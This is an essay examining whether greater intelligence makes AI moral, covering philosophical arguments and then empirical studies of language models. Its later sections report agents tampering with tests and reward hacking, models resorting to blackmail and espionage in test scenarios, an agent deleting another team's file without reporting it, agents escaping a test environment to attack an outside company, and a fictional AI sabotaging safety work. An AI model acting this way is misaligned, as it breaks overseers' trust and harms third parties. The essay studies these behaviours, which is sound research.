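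Moral internalism holds that motivation is part of moral judgement. Dung argues that even its strongest version doesn't guarantee that a mind that knows a lot of ethics will care about it, because internalism is a claim about what we may call a moral judgement and doesn't predict what learning ethics will do to a mind. Many internalists hold only the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

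A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give her friends wise advice without ever feeling any pull to do what she recommends. Strong internalists accept that she could exist but deny that she sincerely judges anything to be right. On their view, she either uses the word "right" as if in quotation marks or doesn't fully have the concept. Suppose a superintelligence declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies that its declaration wasn't a genuine moral judgement, which, as Dung writes, "is not comforting."

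So the argument from moral truth has a flaw very like the one Müller and Cannon found in the argument for catastrophe. "Finding out what is right" can mean getting the answers right, as the professor does. Intelligence may well be enough for that, but internalism doesn't guarantee that action will follow. The phrase can also mean making a judgement that motivates whoever makes it. Action follows more easily from such a judgement, but nobody has shown that intelligence is enough to produce one.

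The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, offers optimists a better argument, because it concerns how minds develop. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, a developer could not easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Railton claims only that morality might normally develop along with intelligence, not that every superintelligence must be moral.

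Dung replies that this would give the AI moral understanding but wouldn't determine its motives. Dung is right if "responding" to a moral consideration only means noticing, for example, that somebody is in pain. But if it also means being moved by the pain, Railton is predicting what training will produce, and a conceptual distinction between understanding and motivation can't refute that prediction.

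Human history gives the prediction some support. In a newsletter post about his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But these scientists all grew up in human families, and their intelligence may have had little to do with whether they supported the Nazis.

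### An AI that has to work out its own goal

An optimist can also try to do without moral truths. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts from the difficulty of saying what a paperclip is, and gets from there to an AI that takes everybody's goals into account. The steps are these:

1. Nobody can write down a goal like "maximise paperclips" in enough detail. Do staples count? What about clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap, or clips in a world where nobody is left with any paper? The AI will have to learn the details of its own goal.
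2. Learning requires a standard of correctness, and for a final goal there seems to be none. If the AI corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. If it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen's way out is to use coherence as the standard. The AI looks for the version of its goal that best fits its other aims and its beliefs about the world, and treats none of them as untouchable.
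3. Coherence has to hold over time. The philosopher Sharon Street describes Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books surgery for a Tuesday and saves money on the anaesthetic. But she knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent planner treats its later selves as partners and doesn't plot against them.
4. Software can copy itself and rewrite itself, so an AI will see no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant that carries on its goal. Looking the other way, it will see that its human designers stand to it as it stands to its descendants. Their wishes are therefore evidence about what its goal is, and they wanted paperclips that somebody could use.
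5. The designers got their own aims partly from other people, so the AI can't draw a sharp line around them either. It ends up trying to reconcile the goals of everyone, and Petersen thinks that this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. An AI has an obvious reason to care what its descendants want, because they will make the paperclips, but it has no such reason to care what its designers wanted. A woman whose parents raised her to take over the family shop can know exactly what they hoped for and why, and still become a dentist. Petersen presents this step as his own addition to ideas he finds in Bostrom.

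He could reply that the woman already has tastes of her own to weigh against her parents' wishes, while an AI that is still learning its goal has no settled preferences. This reply is fair while the goal remains open, but it also means that we can rely on the argument for protection only if the AI does this thinking before it settles on another goal.

Petersen allows a large exception. Somebody might specify a paperclip down to the alloy and the tolerances, and an AI with that goal would have nothing to learn. If such a simple goal could drive a genuine superintelligence, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble." He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He finds each step of his argument plausible but the whole argument much less so, and says he would have given a higher chance before he read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

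### A true morality with no use for humans

Even an AI that discovers the true morality and obeys it fully might not spare us. In Bostrom's best-known illustration of this, which Häggström retells, the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that leads to the greatest surplus of pleasure over suffering. The AI would look for the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second, which Bostrom calls hedonium. Human brains produce far less, because they spend much of their time asleep, bored or worrying, and each needs a body whose matter could be made into hedonium. The AI would therefore convert us along with everything else, which would be the right act under this morality.

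Bostrom proposed a compromise in case we could choose the AI's values. The AI could set aside our galaxy for humans and animals and convert the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, to hedonium (matter arranged to produce pleasure).

The reserve seems to benefit both sides, but it is possible only if the Tall Order fails. An AI that had to obey hedonistic utilitarianism would see the reserve as wasting a galaxy's worth of pleasure. The optimist's premises are therefore worse for us here, because if they were true we could not ask for an exception.

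Müller and Cannon thought that if morality called for human extinction, it would no longer make much sense to call extinction a "risk". Dung similarly says in a footnote that we probably ought not to resist extinction in that case. Both may be right about ethics, but someone who asks whether a superintelligence will kill her children isn't reassured to hear that it will do so only if that is morally right.

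Hedonistic utilitarianism may well be false, and most moral theories give human lives considerable weight. But our confidence in this rests on our own moral judgement, and the argument was attractive because the AI's judgement would be better than ours. The more its morality improves on ours, the less we can predict what it will require of us. Slave owners in 1750 would have been poor judges of how moral progress would affect them. A morality could also favour humanity's survival and still forbid much that people enjoy, such as eating meat.

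### Multiplying the premises

Each of the four premises may seem more likely than not, which makes the conclusion look safer than it is. Suppose you give each a 70% chance of being true, assuming that the ones before it are true. The running totals are:

- Moral realism holds: 70%.
- A superintelligence can also find the moral truths: 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.
- It also acts on them: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%.
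- They also favour human survival: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 24%.

You would need to be about 84% sure of each of four premises to have even odds that all four are true. At 90% each, the probability is only about 66%.

The condition "assuming that the ones before it are true" matters because some of these views are in tension. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. But Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the actual share is probably smaller. Philosophers' opinions don't settle which views are true, but the survey does suggest that 70% is generous for the premise about acting on moral truths.

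The argument from moral truth describes only one way for an AI to turn out well, so a pessimist would be wrong to infer from the 24% that the chance of disaster is 76%. Most kind people were brought up to be kind and have never proved that kindness is objectively good. An AI could likewise behave well because its developers trained it to.

The size of the correction is easy to work out. In the 34% of cases where the AI finds the moral truths and acts on them, its training makes no difference, because it would abandon any trained values that conflicted with morality. That is good for us in 24 percentage points of the 34 and, on the worst assumption, fatal in the other 10. In the remaining 66% of cases, the outcome depends on something else. Call the chance that training makes the AI safe in those cases $t$. The chance that its values leave us alive is then about

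$$0.24 + 0.66\,t.$$

This comes to 31% if training works one time in ten and 83% if it works nine times in ten. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and they ignore the possibility that an AI with bad values would be unable to do much harm. Still, the result depends far more on $t$ than on anything in moral philosophy.

AI companies are trying to raise $t$, and their leaders disagree about how far to trust the results. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Amodei describes the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, which encourages Claude to think of itself as an ethical, balanced and thoughtful person. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says in the same article that he gets nervous when he hears that people think it is safe to keep training "because their model is a nice guy". He also asks whose values a model should have when different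 parts of humanity disagree. A moral realist would have an answer in principle, but developers have to choose without one.

### Pets, rocks and other people's tastes

Public predictions that a smarter AI will be good to us rarely mention realism or internalism. On 5 December 2025 Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank is a major backer of OpenAI, told the president of South Korea that AI would become 10,000 times smarter than humans, which he reckoned is also the gap between a human and a goldfish. RTHK's *Prodigal Son bowled over by advanced AI catch* (2025) reports that he compared our future relationship with such an AI to that of pets with their owners: "We try to make them happy". He added that an artificial superintelligence "does not eat protein", so it would have no need to eat us.

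The point about protein gives a reason to expect restraint, but it removes only one motive for harming us, and not the one that worries pessimists. The pi machine is dangerous in their argument even though it has no need to eat people. The comparison with pets gives no reason, because it only assigns to the AI an attitude that some people have towards some animals. People who are fond of their goldfish also eat tuna, and the gap in intelligence doesn't explain why they treat the two fish differently. The president laughed and said that he was now a bit concerned. Son was making light conversation, and it would be unfair to treat his remarks as his considered case.

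Elon Musk gave a fuller argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The stated mission of Musk's AI company, xAI, is to understand the universe. Musk reasoned that an AI with this aim would have to be curious, and that a curious AI would want to see what becomes of humanity, because "we're more interesting than rocks." Patel objected that people also try to understand the universe but haven't helped chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people have at least set up protected areas for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them.

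When Patel asked why the AI wouldn't prefer something more interesting than humans, Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free up enough material for only a tiny number of extra robots, and that the AI would lose everything it could have learned by watching us. This gives the AI a reason to spare us as long as what we add to its knowledge is worth more to it than the resources we use, even if it isn't fond of us and finds other things more interesting.

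The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, replies that an AI looking for the most interesting use of its resources would compare humans with everything else it could make, not just with rocks. Musk had said that more copies of the same robot would be dull, but the AI could make robots that differ from one another. Mowshowitz also points out that if the AI wants to know where humanity is going, this is easiest to work out when humanity is going nowhere. An AI that kept us because we were interesting might also rearrange our lives to make them more interesting, which we might not enjoy.

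Musk's explanation of what counts as interesting reflects his own tastes. He told Patel that he loves Mars but finds it kind of boring compared with Earth, because it has a bunch of rocks. A geologist might disagree, and an AI might find the distribution of prime numbers more interesting than either planet. Even if an AI shared our interest in people, it might not treat them kindly. Biologists have been curious about fruit flies for more than a century, but few people would want to be treated as the flies are.

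Musk does not claim that intelligence produces curiosity by itself either. He plans to build it in, and he says that he is only talking about probabilities and that the AI may not adhere to its mission. His argument is about training, so it belongs with $t$. He also expects humans to lose control of anything vastly more intelligent than they are, so if the training went wrong, they could not correct it afterward.

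In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to doubt that an AI would be curious unless someone built curiosity into it. People sometimes feel that things are worth exploring for no particular reason. This feeling comes from instincts that evolution shaped because they were useful. The instincts are selective, so a strange squawk from the bathroom makes people curious, but waking up with their hands still attached doesn't. A machine that could estimate the value of investigating the squawk could do so without taking any delight in the unknown. It could then study humanity only for as long as the information was useful.

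### Do minds grow kinder as they grow wiser?

The more general hope is that AIs will become kinder as they get smarter, as many people do when they learn and reflect. In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this happens to some humans, but they call it a contingent fact about humans and not "an iron law of computer science."

Their explanation distinguishes first-order preferences, which are for things in the world, from second-order preferences, which are about what to want. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish to stop wanting cigarettes. People who grow kinder by reflecting often had such a second-order preference already, as when someone wants to be a less jealous friend and thinking helps her become one. An AI might also change as it reflected, but its own second-order preferences would guide the change. Yudkowsky and Soares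 expect these to be as strange as its first-order preferences, so reflection would replace one set of strange preferences with another.

They also describe an AI whose overriding goal is to make tiny titanium cubes. Like Häggström's paperclip maximiser, it would judge any new goal by the old one and keep the old one. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence alone makes minds kind, unless the Tall Order is true. It explains why kindness often accompanies wisdom in people without treating kindness as a consequence of wisdom.

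But they don't expect anyone to build the cube-maker. They introduce it with the words "If somehow" and contrast it with an AI that has a giant mix of odd and sometimes competing drives. An optimist's best reply concerns this second kind of AI. It has no single measure, such as a count of cubes, by which to judge every proposed change. When its drives conflict, it has to settle the conflict somehow, so reflection has a role. Petersen's argument about coherence is also strongest for an AI like this.

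The optimist can add that the mix need not be as strange as Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. Developers train today's leading models on an enormous amount of human writing, including centuries of people admiring kindness and being ashamed of cruelty, and then train them further towards a character that people would approve of. An AI could pick up some of the second-order preferences that make people kinder when they reflect. If it did, reflection might make the AI kinder too.

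This answer replaces the claim that intelligence brings kindness with a claim about where the AI starts. Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute the new claim as well. In *Its Favorite Things*, the introduction to another part of the supplement, they say that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount, and that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem. Musk's point about resources shows why the small amount matters. If keeping humanity alive takes few of a superintelligence's resources, a little concern might be enough, but with no concern at all, even a trivial saving would be a reason not to do it.

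An AI with a human-like mixture of drives also need not resolve the conflicts between them as a human would. The human writing it learns from covers revenge as well as kindness, and training for approval can reward it for pleasing users as well as for helping them. An AI that began with some real concern for people might resolve its conflicts in favour of that concern, while one that mostly wanted their approval might decide, after equally careful thought, to get better at flattery.

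## What do existing AI systems show about intelligence, goals and judgement?

The pi machine, the paperclip maximiser and the titanium cube-maker are imaginary, and each has exactly the goal it was given for the sake of argument. The systems that researchers can test are large language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. Many of these models now work as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Experiments on them bear on the pessimists' assumption that a capable AI will hold its goals steady, and on the optimists' assumption that an AI's judgement will improve along with the rest of its intelligence and that it will act on that judgement.

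### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

A machine can protect its goals only if its preferences are consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has no ranking to protect. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for circular preferences like these in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. The model could answer only "A" or "B", and they presented each pair in both orders so that a model that chose "A" regardless of the options would be counted as indifferent.

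From the answers they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. An outcome $x$ has an average value $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. To compare $x$ with $y$, take the gap between their average values and scale it by the combined spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}.$$

The cumulative normal distribution then turns $d$ into the probability that the model picks $x$. If the average value of $x$ is 1 higher than that of $y$ and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick $x$ about 84% of the time. The more closely a model's choices fit some set of averages and variances, the more coherent its preferences are.

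The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios of outcomes produced circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

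One of the tests is directly relevant to Häggström's argument that an AI would judge any new goal by its old one. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how much the model valued those futures. Larger models were less willing to accept the reversal of a strong preference. The argument predicts this, but the models were only answering questions, and disliking a change does not always lead to acting against it. Mazeika and colleagues write that their results do not indicate that present models actively resist changes to their values.

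The values of larger models also resembled one another more closely. An optimist might hope that this is moral discovery, with different minds arriving separately at the same truths. But their developers trained them on much of the same text, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is the cause. Some of what they found would also make a strange moral truth. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. (More reassuringly, larger models were more opposed to outcomes that gave an AI power through physical force.)

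This convergence does give pessimists a further reason not to treat an AI's goal as a random pick from everything possible.

### Sticking to an assigned goal

An agent can have perfectly consistent preferences and still be easy to talk out of a plan. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. They had each of four models manage a portfolio at an imaginary investment firm, with the goal of maximising profits or, in other runs, minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news articles and stakeholder emails that favoured acting against its goal, but none instructed it to change that goal.

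Their main score measures how much less of the budget the agent puts into suitable stocks when someone pushes it than when nobody does. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. They averaged each score over 20 runs.

When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make money. In the profit runs, the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest, with scores above 0.9. Adding a few sentences to tell the agent that this was its only goal significantly reduced drift in all four models.

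I doubt that all of this was a loss of purpose. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by arguing that the agent could help pension funds. Developers train models to have these qualities, so the agent may have been following a more basic goal than the one in its instructions. Similarly, a nurse told to clear the waiting room might stop to treat a heart attack because her more basic goal is to care for patients.

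In a harder test, the agent's real goal was to minimise emissions, but its instructions told it to pursue profit first as a means to that end, then switch back once it had met a set target. The AI that pessimists describe would have to keep means and ends apart like this for a very long time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested its new money correctly in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, though it was slightly slow to sell its old stocks in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its goal after 16 steps.

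Arike and colleagues think the main cause was imitation. A long stretch of meaningless text between the instructions and the decision did little damage. But the models drifted more when the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense sentences, and those that had drifted most before tended to drift most here. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

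Ten months later, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models and strongly worded instructions. Under pressure, every model kept to the goal of profit for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. Drift returned when they gave each model the record of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted and had it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally followed that agent's example. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal.

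They also let a model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its original instructions to call for lower emissions. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This could be the stubbornness that pessimists predict, but a habit of continuing whatever came before would also explain it. The same habit would explain why Qwen3-235B had abandoned its goal to follow another model's record. An agent with this habit would keep or lose its goal depending on what its record contained, whereas Häggström's maximiser keeps its goal because changing it would mean fewer paperclips.

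The goals in these experiments are also assigned, and an assigned goal may not be a model's final goal. If a model's final goal is to follow its instructions, that goal hasn't changed when the model stops pursuing profit in response to new instructions.

Training can alter a model more deeply than instructions do. If a company trains a finished model further on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, the model can start to behave badly on unrelated matters. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the damage as broad but uneven, with the model doing much worse on some questions than on others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. For one such training run, they tried a range of learning schedules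 and found none that taught the narrow task equally well while clearly reducing the wider bad behaviour.

Developers can still change a model's behaviour, sometimes much more widely than they meant to. The AI that pessimists describe would stop them if it could. Because a model in training today has little opportunity to do this, the ease of changing it is weak evidence about whether a more powerful model would cooperate.

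### Consistently wrong, or just erratic?

Pessimists mostly fear an AI that pursues the wrong goal competently and persistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of what AI gets wrong looks like that. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy has a bias, while one that gives a different reading every time has variance. They divide an AI's errors in the same way:

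$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

They call variance's share of the total error-incoherence:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}.$$

At 0 the AI makes the same mistakes every time, and at 1 its mistakes have no pattern.

To measure how incoherent AI models' errors are, researchers collected at least 30 responses to each task from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, software repairs, and questions about how an AI should behave. In every setting, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked a question about being disconnected, although the theory of instrumental convergence would suggest that it should have a firm view on the subject.

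Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs may sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

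That conclusion needs some care, because error-incoherence is a proportion. Take some invented figures:

- A small model has a total error of 0.40, half from bias and half from variance. Its error-incoherence is 50%.
- A large model has a total error of 0.10, made up of 0.02 from bias and 0.08 from variance. Its error-incoherence is 80%.

The large model counts as more incoherent than the small one, although its variance is lower (0.08 rather than 0.20) and it is more dependable in every respect. The incoherence percentage can therefore rise even as an AI gets better at carrying out plans, including bad ones.

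What the errors are about also matters. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time has a bias, but no hidden goal. And an agent with a fixed goal may produce widely varying outcomes because it tries a different method each time, as a burglar might try a different window each night.

Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rises with scale, while in this study it sometimes falls. I think both results can be right. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between two short sentences, which is like answering an easy question, and the larger Qwen3 models also became more coherent on easy questions. Incoherence grows on long, hard tasks. A model could therefore have settled preferences and still pursue them erratically, which is a problem for pessimists, since taking over the world would be an extremely long and hard task. But combining several attempts reduced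 the incoherence, and an AI could do that for itself, so this obstacle is not permanent.

### Knowing better and doing it anyway

The optimists' case depends on an AI having good judgement and acting on it. There is some evidence that models can sound wise. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without being told that GPT-4 had written some and people had written the others. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy the evaluations seemed. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and I expect current models to do at least as well. But the ratings measure what readers find convincing, and developers train models to give answers that people like, so a model could do well on this test without being right about ethics.

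AI models' conduct has not improved as fast as their capabilities. *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, a post on LessWrong, describes an experiment that gave four leading models a simple sorting task under 24 combinations of threats, difficulty and prohibitions. When the task was impossible, the agents often tampered with the tests that checked their work, sometimes even when the instructions explicitly forbade it. They often admitted that they were acting dishonestly to avoid failure.

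Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models in scenarios where they had to choose between giving up a goal and doing something harmful. According to passages reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider that Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to do the harm. They resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage through deliberate reasoning, not confusion, and some recognised that this was wrong. Anthropic designed the scenarios to limit the models' options and knew of no such case in real use at the time, so the study shows what models can do under pressure, not how often they do it.

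AI agents sometimes cheat on ordinary tasks by earning a good score through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered opportunities to skip checks, infer answers from stray information or tamper with the scoring. The models wrote out a rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, and Thaman suggests that they often present the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving.

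An agent that sincerely mistakes tampering for legitimate problem-solving has made an error of judgement, which greater intelligence might correct. But if an agent calls the tampering dishonest and does it anyway, it already has the right answer, and more intelligence would add nothing it lacked. The same gap separates the professor's ethics papers from her conduct. An internalist can still deny that the agent sincerely judged the act to be wrong. In that case, though, what the agent writes about right and wrong is a poor guide to what it will do, so people who rely on its apparent wisdom still have the same problem.

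People also cheat while knowing they shouldn't, so the gap between knowing what is right and doing it isn't unique to AI systems. This doesn't much help optimists who expect intelligence alone to close that gap, because the best evidence for their view would be that intelligence had already closed it in humans.

### Why do some models cheat more than others?

In December 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, gives each agent ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which it cheats. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The rates differ enormously:

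| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with publicly available weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

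The small differences near the top may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to explain that way.

Greater capability could raise or lower the rate of cheating. A stronger model can complete more tasks honestly, but it is also better at finding loopholes. The table can't separate the effects of capability and training, because a company that releases a better model has usually changed both. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and either greater capability or different training could explain the drop.

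*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models cheated in 33.0% of all runs and 37.1% of apparent successes. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, and under these the models cheated in only 8.5% of runs. The models had the same abilities throughout, so they were able to avoid most of the cheating, and a paragraph of instructions was enough to make them do so.

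The instructions did not work on everyone. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and some of the cheating moved from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own infrastructure. In four models the rate even went up, though with only 23 runs for each model under each set of instructions, some of that could be luck. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes ignore a prohibition while citing it in their reasoning. (MIRI is the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work.)

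Emergent misalignment supports the same conclusion as the change of instructions, because a little extra training can transform a model's conduct without making it much more or less capable. I therefore think differences in training probably explain more of the spread in Gray Swan's results than differences in capability do. Researchers could test this by training several copies of one model differently and putting them all through the same 25 scenarios.

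Capability still matters relative to the difficulty of the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. The training that discourages cheating seems to work only when the model can find an honest solution. Cheating also depends on circumstances. Simple changes that closed loopholes cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

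An optimist could find the effect of difficulty on cheating reassuring, since a superintelligence would find most tasks easy and have little need to cheat. But people would presumably give it the problems that nobody else could solve. If it couldn't solve some of those either, it would face the same situation as the agents given the impossible sorting task.

The same pressure for a score produced a much more dramatic case in July 2026. Faisal recounts that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company that had no part in setting the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The case makes Müller and Cannon's imaginary Go program, which robs a bank to bribe its opponent, seem less far-fetched.

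The combination they found arbitrary has now occurred in practice. The agents saw far beyond the board and kept chasing the score. The incident shows that a system can take in far more of the world in pursuit of a goal without its attitude to the goal changing, though one incident can't show that the agents were incapable of questioning it.

### Tasks with an answer key

Existing models are strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. In the simulation by Menon and colleagues, several models inferred that their goal had changed and put all their new money into the right stocks, but didn't sell the old ones. A junior clerk who understood the instructions would have done both. People who appeal to unlimited capability usually overlook this unevenness because they treat intelligence as a single quantity, and so assume that an AI far better than people in one field would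 be far better in the rest.

The unevenness has some pattern. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They report rapid progress on verifiable tasks. To test open-ended ones, they have begun giving leading agents long, messy assignments, including research on AI. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers the agents produced. These are first results, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models. Reviewers also reject many papers by people. Still, open-ended research requires an agent to decide which question is worth asking, which is close to what Müller and Cannon's general does when she works out what the problem is.

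A plausible reason for this gap is that developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check each answer, but nobody has an answer key for whether a research question was worth asking or a compromise was fair. If this is right, moral judgement is among the abilities we should least expect to keep pace with mathematics. Optimists who expect a model to be wise because it can prove theorems are then generalising from the tasks that are easiest to train to one of the hardest.

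Running a country after a coup has no answer key either, so a pessimist can't infer that ability from proofs any more than an optimist can infer wisdom. But some steps in a takeover are easy to check, such as whether an attacker has broken into a server. So are some steps in finding a cure, such as whether a molecule binds to a protein. Both camps could therefore be right that AI will manage certain steps and wrong to assume that it will also manage the rest.

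AI models, like people, can also be trustworthy in one respect and not in another. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than those from OpenAI and Anthropic, but were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads.

### From present models to a superintelligence

Claims about every intelligent system are the easiest to check now. For example, agents given an impossible sorting task have already acted dishonestly despite being able to recognise the dishonesty, which would refute an optimist who claimed that any system with that ability will refrain from dishonest acts. But both optimists and pessimists usually limit their claims to "sufficiently intelligent" systems. They can always raise that threshold, so no failure by a present model can count against them.

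Optimists and pessimists could make their claims testable by predicting what will change as AI systems become more capable. An optimist might predict that, among models trained by the same method, larger ones will act against their own stated judgement less often. A pessimist might predict that larger models will take steps to keep their goals, not just express a preference for keeping them in a questionnaire. Gray Swan's comparison doesn't test the optimist's prediction, because its models come from companies that use different methods. Mazeika and colleagues tested only the preferences that models express in questionnaires, not whether models take steps to keep their goals.

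Even a clear trend may not continue beyond the sizes researchers have measured, and some findings go out of date within months. Arike and colleagues advised against using their simulation to compare future models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had a nearly perfect score in its harder tests. By the following March, newer agents had shown that they could hold a goal under pressure, but they did not do so reliably when Menon and colleagues gave them another agent's record.

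If training explains most of the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%, results from present models carry over to a superintelligence to the extent that its developers train it in a similar way. A superintelligence that learned from human writing and people's approval might well inherit some of today's habits, including cheating when honest work fails, while one that other AIs designed by methods nobody has used yet might share none of them. No model in these experiments, not even the agents that attacked Hugging Face, was in a position to overpower the people testing it.

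## Do both sides give AI powers that they withhold from the rest of the world?

Whether an AI could overpower people depends on what tools the people have as well as on what the AI can do. An army with rifles easily beats one with spears, but not one that got rifles at the same time. People arguing about superintelligence can easily picture the AI as it might be in ten years and everything else as it is now. A pessimist who does this imagines a future AI attacking present-day hospitals, software and governments. An optimist can make a similar mistake by imagining an AI that understands biology well enough to cure every disease, in a world where nobody uses that understanding to make people sick.

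### A disaster with cures in it

The best-known recent scenario of catastrophe is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. It has two endings. In the hopeful one, the leading AI company slows down and people stay in control. The disaster goes like this:

1. In September 2027 a fictional American company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, and it does not share the company's goals.
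2. The company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work. But a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it.
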